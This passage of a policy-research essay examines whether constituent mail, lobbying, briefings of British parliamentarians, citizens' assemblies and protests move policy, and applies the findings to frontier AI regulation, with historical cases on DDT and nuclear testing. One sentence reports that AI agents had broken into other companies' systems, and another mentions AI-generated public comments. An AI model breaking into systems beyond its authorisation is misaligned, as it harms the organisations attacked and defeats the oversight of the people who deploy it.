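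Email may also be losing its value as a sign of what voters want. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, reports that one public body in Southern California received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments. A state senate bill would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under open-meeting laws. Legislators who suspect that their mail is AI-generated have good reason to discount it, including the letters that worried constituents wrote themselves.

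Professional lobbyists have done less well than constituents. In four experiments in two state legislatures, three lobbyists, including a citizen advocate and the president of a trade association, offered expert advice on pending bills to randomly chosen legislators. Their advice had no clear effect on whether legislators sponsored the bills or supported them on social media. This favours Culpepper and Olson over Haas, since phone calls give a legislator some idea of how people may vote, and expert advice usually doesn't. But the bills had already been drafted, and advice might matter more before legislators settle on the wording.

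### Changing a policy

The best experimental evidence that knowledge can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities, one testing whether politicians wanted and believed research findings and the other whether they acted on them.

In the first experiment, 764 officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a real study had found. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result usually moved their estimate towards it, though about a quarter didn't change their estimate at all. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, but less than a standard statistical model would recommend. They showed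 no general tendency to ignore unwelcome findings.

The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what several trials had found and gave the mayors a short written summary. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

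Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked officials whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7% said it did. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The result is encouraging but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Across all invited mayors, including those who stayed away, the increase was only about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3).

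Mayors who could not run again seemed about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could. This is some evidence against the view that politicians act only to win votes, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The mayors could also send the letters without anyone's permission, so there were unusually few steps between persuading them and changing policy.

The policy was also unusually easy to accept. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money that mayors want, and no industry had a reason to oppose them. Hjort and colleagues warn that better information may not have the same effect when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. Mandatory audits of frontier developers would be both expensive and politically sensitive, at least for the companies. The experiment shows that ignorance sometimes prevents a useful policy, but it doesn't show what happens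 when the organised interests Olson described want officials to do nothing.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials in the United States also lacked knowledge about AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

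The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022, about as many expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good (37%) as bad (35%). In 2023, only 22% expected a good effect and 55% a bad one. The survey can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, but no campaign had briefed these officials one by one. The release of a striking product and the publicity around it may have influenced them more than years of argument.

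Despite the support for regulation, many officials did not feel ready to regulate. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Disputes over data centres have since made that expectation look wrong in many places. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern county and town officials, who have no authority over how companies train frontier models.

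### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties in person about the threat from AI. Roughly a third were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and a third sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Leticia García Martínez, who led much of this work, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that most of them knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot.

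The group asked parliamentarians to sign a short public statement. It says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

Signing publicly is politically riskier than clicking on a fact sheet, so ControlAI's campaign drew a stronger commitment than the email experiments did. But the campaign had no control group, and the parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may already have been worried. The number of signatures shows that concern about existential risk had become respectable in Westminster, but it doesn't show how much of that concern ControlAI created.

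The campaign was asking for something the government had already promised. Labour's 2024 election manifesto, published before the briefings began, proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, was vaguer and named no AI bill. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed legislation to stay close to the Trump administration. The bill was still stalled in December 2026.

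The British system explains much of this. The government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, so a backbench MP convinced of a danger usually can't bring a bill to a decisive vote. Peers can delay most bills but cannot force the government to introduce one, and members of the devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster. Even if 100 of the signatories had been MPs, they would have been only 15% of the Commons. A British backbencher who learns about AI risk still has to persuade ministers, whereas a Brazilian mayor who learned that reminder letters worked could start sending them.

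ControlAI's work could still matter if a serious incident opens one of Kingdon's policy windows, because ministers would find many colleagues who already supported a law. Until then, the case is good evidence that a small organisation can win officials' attention and public support and still not get a rule, even when the governing party has promised one.

### Citizens' assemblies

Some campaigners want ministers to hand some decisions about AI to the public. On 28 February 2026, protesters marched in London to the offices of AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition behind the march asked the government to support binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. It also wanted a global pause on frontier research.

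A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen mostly by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. It is close to Dewey's ideal of ordinary people judging what experts have found. Most assemblies are advisory, and what happens to their advice depends a good deal on who has to act on it.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people between October 2019 and June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

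The government and parliament then weakened many of the convention's other proposals. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A proposed referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The convention influenced the law, but its members could not enforce Macron's promise.

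Ireland's best-known assemblies led to referendums. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62% of voters approved in 2015. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 people and a chair then recommended ending the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters supported the change in 2018.

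Both Irish bodies, like the French one, could only advise. The binding decision came from the voters, because the Irish constitution can be amended only by referendum. Politicians still had to agree to hold the vote, and they never held one on many of the convention's other recommendations. In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments on the family and care that originated in a later assembly, although the government had changed the wording.

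The French convention had a much harder political task than its Irish counterparts. Marriage and abortion could each become a single question, and Irish opinion had been moving for years. The French convention had 149 proposals, many of which would have cost particular industries money. The use of referendums in Ireland, rather than a promise as in France, may therefore not be the only reason the results differed.

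The Irish assembly that considered abortion also considered climate change, which allows a fairer comparison. In 2017, 89% of its members supported a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming. The tax did not require a referendum, farmers are a powerful organised interest, and the government did not introduce it. Some of the assembly's other climate recommendations did influence later policy. The same citizens, using much the same procedure, had a large effect on abortion policy but a less consistent one on climate policy.

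AI regulation has more in common with the climate proposals, because its costs would fall on a few well-organised companies and its details are technical. If an assembly made 100 recommendations on AI, ministers could accept the easy ones and claim to have listened. A narrower question, such as whether a regulator should be able to stop the training of a dangerous model, would be harder to weaken and easier to put to a vote.

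In Britain, only Parliament, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law, could give an assembly's decisions legal force, and a later Parliament could take that force away. Legislators can commit themselves in advance to some extent. In 2011 they passed an act that would have automatically brought in a new voting system if the public had approved it in a referendum, which it didn't. Campaigners could ask for something similar on AI, with the text of the law settled before the vote. If ministers merely promised to implement whatever an assembly decided, its members would be in the same position as the 150 French citizens.

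## Statistical studies of public opinion and policy

An experiment with mayors or legislators covers one kind of decision at a time. Political scientists have also compared public opinion with what governments did on hundreds of issues over several decades. They use the term "policy responsiveness" for how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Their work covers how public preferences affect the rules governments adopt, but usually not how people came to hold those preferences.

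### How researchers measure responsiveness

One method is to find cases in which public opinion changed and check whether policy then moved in the same direction. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro did this for the United States in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They found 357 significant shifts in opinion by comparing answers to questions that pollsters had repeated word for word between 1935 and 1979. For each shift, they compared policy at the time of the first survey with policy a year after the last.

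Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. In 33% it didn't change, and the remaining few were unclear. When policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. Policy matched opinion more often when opinion had shifted a lot. But pollsters mostly ask about subjects in the news, so these figures probably overstate how often governments follow the public on obscure questions, such as how soon a company must report an AI incident.

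In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared US states rather than points in time, estimating support for 39 policies in each state. A national poll includes very few people from a small state such as Wyoming, so they used national surveys to estimate how opinion varied with age, race, education and location. They then weighted those estimates by the number of people of each type in each state.

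States where a policy was more popular were more likely to have it, but state policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time. To see how both can be true, suppose that 55% of voters support compulsory AI audits in ten states and 75% support them in another ten. If two of the first ten states and six of the second ten require audits, then states with more support are more likely to require them, but only eight of the 20 states do what most of their voters want. A campaign that raised support in one of these states could make a law more likely and still probably not get one.

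Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched public opinion more closely on more salient issues, as Culpepper would expect. They also found that parties and ideology pushed states' policies further apart than their voters' views were.

### Whose preferences count

A government can appear to follow the public when it is really following richer citizens who want the same thing. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate these influences. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

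For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and people at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. These "elites" were affluent rather than extremely rich. They also built an index of how many of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change. The table gives the coefficient for each influence, first alone and then in a model with all three.

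| Influence | On its own | With the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so the coefficient for average citizens on its own means that a proposal with the highest support among them was 64 percentage points more likely to succeed than one with the lowest. When the model also includes the affluent and the interest groups, that difference falls to 3 points. The standard error is 8 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 19 points, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

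Proposals for change often failed, whoever supported them. When 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. The three influences together explained about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so the model omitted most of what determined whether a particular proposal succeeded.

Critics pointed out that average and affluent citizens usually agree. The correlation between their preferences in these data is 0.78. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about 90% of the 1,779 issues. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income citizens 47%, which suggests that the rich had only a slight advantage.

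When the two groups agree, their separate effects are hard to estimate. If a bill passes with 70% support in both groups, its passage gives no evidence of which group legislators were responding to. The estimates therefore depend on cases where the groups differ, often by only a few points, and some of those differences are survey error. In a 2015 article, Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the method could underestimate real influence by average citizens.

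Gilens and Page replied that getting what you want because richer people happen to want it too is not the same as having influence. They called this "democracy by coincidence", since average citizens would lose whenever the affluent changed their minds. They also argued that their sample was large enough to separate the two groups' influence. This argument is reasonable, though limited. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.78 between two predictors makes each coefficient's standard error about 1.6 times larger than if they were uncorrelated, which is tolerable with 1,779 cases.

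Counting which majority won also ignores how far apart the groups are. If 51% of one group and 49% of the other support a change, the groups count as disagreeing, but if 90% and 55% support it, they count as agreeing. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens examined issues where support differed by at least ten points and found that policy followed the preferences of affluent people and had no clear relationship with what middle-income people wanted. Overall, the evidence that affluent people have more influence is stronger than the evidence that everyone else has almost none.

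AI regulation may be another issue on which the groups mostly agree. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain. People with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. They supported government authority over technology firms more than others did. If Gilens and Page are right, the main obstacle to AI regulation is therefore likely to be organised interests rather than affluent voters.

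### Which way the influence runs

Even a strong correlation between opinion and policy would not establish that opinion changed policy. Politicians can influence their voters' opinions. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that people often choose a politician first and adopt the politician's view on an issue afterwards. An event can also change both opinion and policy. If AI agents attack a hospital, voters and senators may both become alarmed, and the senators may then pass a law that they would have passed regardless of public opinion. Checking that opinion changed before policy helps to rule out politicians' influence on voters, but not the effect of a shared event.

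These datasets record what people wanted but not why, so they cannot by themselves show whether persuasion changed policy. A campaign affects policy through public opinion only if it changes people's minds and officials respond to the change. Suppose a campaign raises average citizens' support for a proposal by a twentieth of Gilens and Page's scale. If the 0.64 coefficient were a true effect, the proposal would become 3.2 percentage points more likely to succeed. If the true effect were 0.03, the gain would be 0.15 points. The campaign's effect on policy therefore depends heavily on how much of the correlation is causal.

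Opinion also reacts to policy, sometimes by moving in the opposite direction. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that when people tell a pollster they want more or less of something, they are comparing what they have with what they would like:

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

Here *P*\* is the amount of policy the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is its demand for more. If people want 70 units of regulation and have 40, *R* is 30. A law that raises regulation to 60 cuts *R* to 10, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence spending and several social programmes. When spending rose, support for further increases fell.

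Campaigners could easily misread AI polls for this reason. Support for "more regulation" should fall after a strong law passes, which would be a sign of success rather than of the public turning against regulation. Support can also rise without persuasion if a government weakens its rules, or if AI becomes more capable and people think the existing rules no longer cover it. The model works only if people notice what the government has done, which is easier with a war budget than with a technical standard.

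To isolate the effect of a campaign, researchers need something that changes its size without otherwise affecting politics. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rain. The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. The researchers compared counties where it rained that day with dry counties, allowing for how likely rain was in each place. Rain kept people at home but presumably did not itself change their views on taxes.

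For example, suppose otherwise similar counties had 1,000 protesters in dry weather and 600 in wet weather, and Republicans later won 800 more votes in the dry ones. Dividing 800 votes by the 400 extra protesters gives two votes per protester. In the real data, each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote in the 2010 elections. Places with dry weather also had a stronger local movement afterwards and more people who agreed with it. Members of Congress from districts with larger protests voted more conservatively.

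This is some of the best evidence that public campaigning can change what legislators do, but it depends on rain having affected the later votes only through the rallies. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Jonathan Mellon questioned studies of this type because earlier research had linked the weather to nearly 200 other variables. Rain also falls on neighbouring counties together, so the data contain fewer independent comparisons than there are counties. And the Tea Party worked largely through elections, whose results are binding, with help from well-funded conservative groups.

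Protests can also help the other side. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by roughly two percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. He also used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests of 1968, and concluded that they probably moved white voters towards the Republicans. No comparable study exists for protests about AI, which have so far been small.

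### Support for AI regulation

Polls on AI measure at least three things that people often confuse: whether respondents want regulation, whether they think AI could endanger humanity, and how salient the subject is to them.

Support for AI regulation is high in recent American polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 80% said regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19% said promoting innovation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California. In that survey, 76% thought the government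 was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Even among people who used AI every day, 73% thought government regulation of AI and data centres was too weak.

People agree less about particular remedies. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults in mid-September whether companies should pause AI development to reduce the risks, and 48% favored a pause while 31% favored continuing. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the speed of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. A legislator could cite the 86% to support an audit bill but not a halt.

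The questions also make regulation easy to choose. A respondent gives up nothing by choosing "protecting the public", and few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose it. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. One proposal might put safety first under government control, while the other put innovation first and left companies in charge. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

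Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (about 56% to 44%). They preferred government control to self-regulation by technology firms by only about 3 points overall. American, British, German and Chinese respondents preferred government control, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two. The public's preference for safety therefore seems more secure than its preference for a binding rule.

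Party divisions also persist. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would handle AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap is large, though it was the smallest of any issue in the survey. Voters from both parties may want regulation and still reject a bill because of who proposed it.

British support is just as high, and the government has done less in response. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which more than four in five Britons favoured an independent authority for generative AI. In December 2025, the research project *UK Compass* found that 85% of an effective sample of 2,774 adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% also distrusted the government's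 ability to control AI, including many who wanted stronger laws.

*UK Compass* wrongly presents its 85% as the latest figure in a years-long rise from 62% and 72% in surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, explains that the 62% and 72% were people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, which is a different question from whether Britain needs stronger laws. An 89% figure from the institute's late-2025 survey comes from a third question, whether companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them.

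The rise from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in 2024 is sounder evidence, because the question was the same both times. Over roughly the same period, the British government promised a binding law and then delayed it. Page and Shapiro would have counted this as a case in which opinion changed without a change in policy. It may also be an example of Wlezien's thermostat, with people wanting more regulation because AI was spreading while the law stayed the same.

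### Belief that AI could endanger humanity

In October 2026, 62% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Other polls from the same autumn gave higher and lower figures.

| Poll of American adults in 2026 | Belief or concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
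| The Blaze on Public First, September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | 62% |
| The Blaze on Public First, September | The risk is significant, or destruction is almost certain | 37% |
| The Blaze on Public First, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Most of the variation probably comes from the wording. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can agree that AI "could" endanger humankind and be somewhat concerned, but would hardly call destruction almost certain. The 62% is therefore the share of people who take the possibility seriously, and far fewer expect it to happen. Public First also asked the same question in Britain and four other countries. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% of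 people in each country saw at least a moderate risk, and that 12% on average thought destruction almost certain.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of those who worry about human survival may therefore be thinking of a dictator or terrorist using powerful AI, rather than of humans losing control of it.

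It is surprising that the Reuters/Ipsos figure held steady, because between the two polls AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and several industry leaders had called for a slower pace. Two ordinary polls can easily miss a change of three or four points, but probably not one of ten. Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period when it asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, then changed little and was 52% again in June 2026.

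Nearly all of that increase came in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when researchers also published their best-known open letters about extinction. Pew's data can't separate the effect of the letters from the effect of ChatGPT. But if public warnings steadily raised concern, one would expect it to have grown over the next three years, and it hardly did.

Opinion on nearer harms has moved more. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The September poll had 1,277 respondents,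 and if August's was about as large, that change could easily be chance.

### Whether Seismic found falling concern

Seismic's argument that warnings of extinction have failed does not imply that fewer people now worry about AI, so it is consistent with the steady Reuters/Ipsos figure. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was "holding steady", with around 60% of people worried in various polls, almost exactly the Reuters/Ipsos result. The Seismic Foundation's press release from the previous July even described growing tension over AI.

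Trippenbach and colleagues mention polling that suggested a decline in concern about AI's harms, and other research that found growing cautious optimism. Both can be true while fear of catastrophe stays level, because the questions differ. A person who has found a chatbot useful at work may worry less about AI in general and still think a future system could escape control. The populations also differ. Seismic's own survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries, four of them European, whereas Reuters/Ipsos polls only Americans and would not detect a fall in concern in Poland or Germany.

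This confusion is common because few pollsters repeat a question long enough to establish a trend. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and still found a shortage of good tracking surveys. They warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. An apparent trend between two polls from different companies is therefore likely to reflect a change in the question.

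What Seismic did find in June 2025 was low salience, even though most people worried about AI when a pollster raised the subject.

### How important people think AI is

By 2026, most American voters considered AI regulation urgent. In the Fox News poll, 40% thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. But voters rated the issue by itself, not against other problems. A voter can call AI, hospital bills and the border all extremely urgent, then choose a candidate based only on hospital bills. A poll has to ask people to rank problems, or to name the most important one unprompted, to measure salience as politicians experience it.

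In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This result and the November exit polls suggest that the subject had become much more prominent since Seismic's survey. But people who follow a story for a week won't necessarily base their vote on it.

*UK Compass* makes the bolder claim that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map" in Britain. People who had stopped supporting Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed, and less inclined to think the government was protecting them. The survey also found more concern among women, who were leaving the party faster than men. But someone who has lost faith in the government over the cost of living may well give gloomier answers about AI too, even if AI had no part in their decision to leave. According to *UK Compass*, AI anxiety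 is not the only cause of the shift. To find out whether it is a cause at all, researchers would need to ask the same voters about AI and their party several times and see which changed first.

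## Past technologies: pesticides, nuclear weapons, CFCs, smoking and climate

Pollsters have asked about AI for only a few years, and most AI laws are newer still. With older technologies, such as pesticides and nuclear weapons, historians can trace events from the first warnings to the eventual rules, and date the changes that came before and after anyone was compelled to act.

### Silent Spring and the DDT ban

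Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) is probably the best-known example of a book that changed a law. Carson, a marine biologist, described how insecticides such as DDT persist in the environment and build up in birds and fish. Ten years later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned DDT on American crops. In *Rhetoric and Response*, the historian Mart (2010) calls Carson the "godmother" of both the ban and the agency.

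Farmers and foresters had already started to give up DDT before *Silent Spring* came out in 1962. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), American use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and fell to just under 12 million in the early 1970s, a drop of 85% before the ban. The agency attributes the decline to insect resistance, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

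Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, published in 1962, can't have caused the fall in DDT use between 1959 and 1962, and some restrictions came earlier still. The Forest Service banned spraying on strips of its land around water in 1957. The Department of Agriculture cut the area it sprayed from 4.9 million acres that year to just over 100,000 in 1967. But the book spread concern far beyond specialists, and within a year of its publication the president's science advisers recommended phasing out DDT. Three more expert reports had agreed by the end of 1969, but DDT remained legal on cotton, which accounted for over 80% of remaining US use.

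Lawsuits ended the delay. In January 1971, a federal appeals court instructed the EPA to issue cancellation notices for DDT's remaining uses, because the government had already found "substantial questions" about its safety (Environmental Law Reporter, *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, 1971). The notices led to a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner sided with DDT's defenders and recommended withdrawing the cancellations (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him in June 1972. A less determined administrator might have accepted the recommendation despite the same public concern.

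The ban mattered even though use had already fallen so far, because some growers would evidently have gone back to DDT if the law had let them. In 1975 Louisiana asked to spray 2.25 million pounds of DDT on its cotton, nearly a fifth of what the whole country had used in a year before the ban, and the EPA refused. Manufacturers also fought the ban, and EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* notes that their lawsuits were still pending when it came into force.

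Opposition to the DDT ban might have been fiercer if makers and users had had fewer alternatives. Makers could still export DDT, and exports had grown from 12% of production in 1950 to 67% in 1969. Farmers could buy other insecticides, although some were so poisonous to handlers that the government had to set up a training programme.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Nuclear testing became a public issue when it began to contaminate food. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers had expected. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. By 1959 radioactive strontium was appearing in American wheat and milk.

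Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes the campaign that followed. Its main organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran numerous newspaper advertisements and filled Madison Square Garden with supporters. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt to nuclear testing.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun that halt in autumn 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, though nothing bound them to it. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed tests during a crisis over Berlin, and the Americans followed within weeks. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Voluntary restraint between rivals worked for almost three years, then collapsed as soon as one of them stopped, much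 as one would expect in a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

The American documents that Burr and Montford published suggest that public opinion mattered to presidents, especially opinion abroad. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954. But John F. Kennedy also wanted a treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to China. The military and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. Negotiations for a complete ban failed because the Americans wanted at least five or six verification inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

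The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. It resembled a January 1959 proposal by John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed a complete ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

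Historians sympathetic to the campaign give it a larger role. An account published by History News Network claims that renewed protests made Kennedy wait eight months before resuming atmospheric tests. Wittner's *Looking Back* stresses the work of Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins's influence came partly from personal access to both leaders, which few campaigners have. Even so, years of protest had helped make the treaty popular, and the administration needed that popularity to win over doubtful senators.

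The three signatories never again tested a weapon in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and together carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests by 1980. This contrast exaggerates the treaty's effect, because governments that planned to keep testing had good reason not to join. But the two superpowers had already broken an informal halt, and they kept the formal one through later crises. Each could also easily detect the other's violations. The health benefit was considerable. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from earlier tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

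The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's 1964 convention, and the group disbanded. Boyer attributes the decline partly to better relations with Moscow and partly to the fact that people could not see underground tests.

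This is an awkward precedent for the Seismic Foundation's hope that concern about AI's nearer harms will lead to measures against catastrophe. The campaign used fallout, the nearer harm, to draw attention to nuclear war, the existential one. After the government removed the danger from fallout, the missiles remained but much of the public pressure disappeared.

### The freeze, The Day After and the 1987 treaty

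Mass protest returned in the early 1980s. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that the campaign collected 2.3 million signatures and nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. Voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums that autumn. Support averaged 72% in 1983 polls.

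These referendums had no legal force over foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Ronald Reagan opposed a freeze, won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated one.

At the height of the campaign, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of those watching television at the time. Researchers ran national telephone surveys before and after the broadcast, and *Before and after the day after* found that the film did not change people's views on armaments or nuclear war. The film produced no new wave of activism either. Unexpectedly, viewers rallied round the president.

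Most Americans already feared nuclear war and supported a freeze, so the film had few people left to persuade. It may have had more effect on Reagan, who watched it in advance and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, which was not the conclusion the freeze movement wanted him to draw.

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker write in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that the treaty required the two countries to eliminate 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. These were only 3 to 4% of the world's nuclear arsenals, but deeper cuts followed from 1991.

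Whether the protesters deserve credit is still disputed. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* disputes this, citing former Soviet leaders who denied that the American build-up had intimidated them. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements. He also wrote in his memoirs that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head", meaning the American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within 15 minutes.

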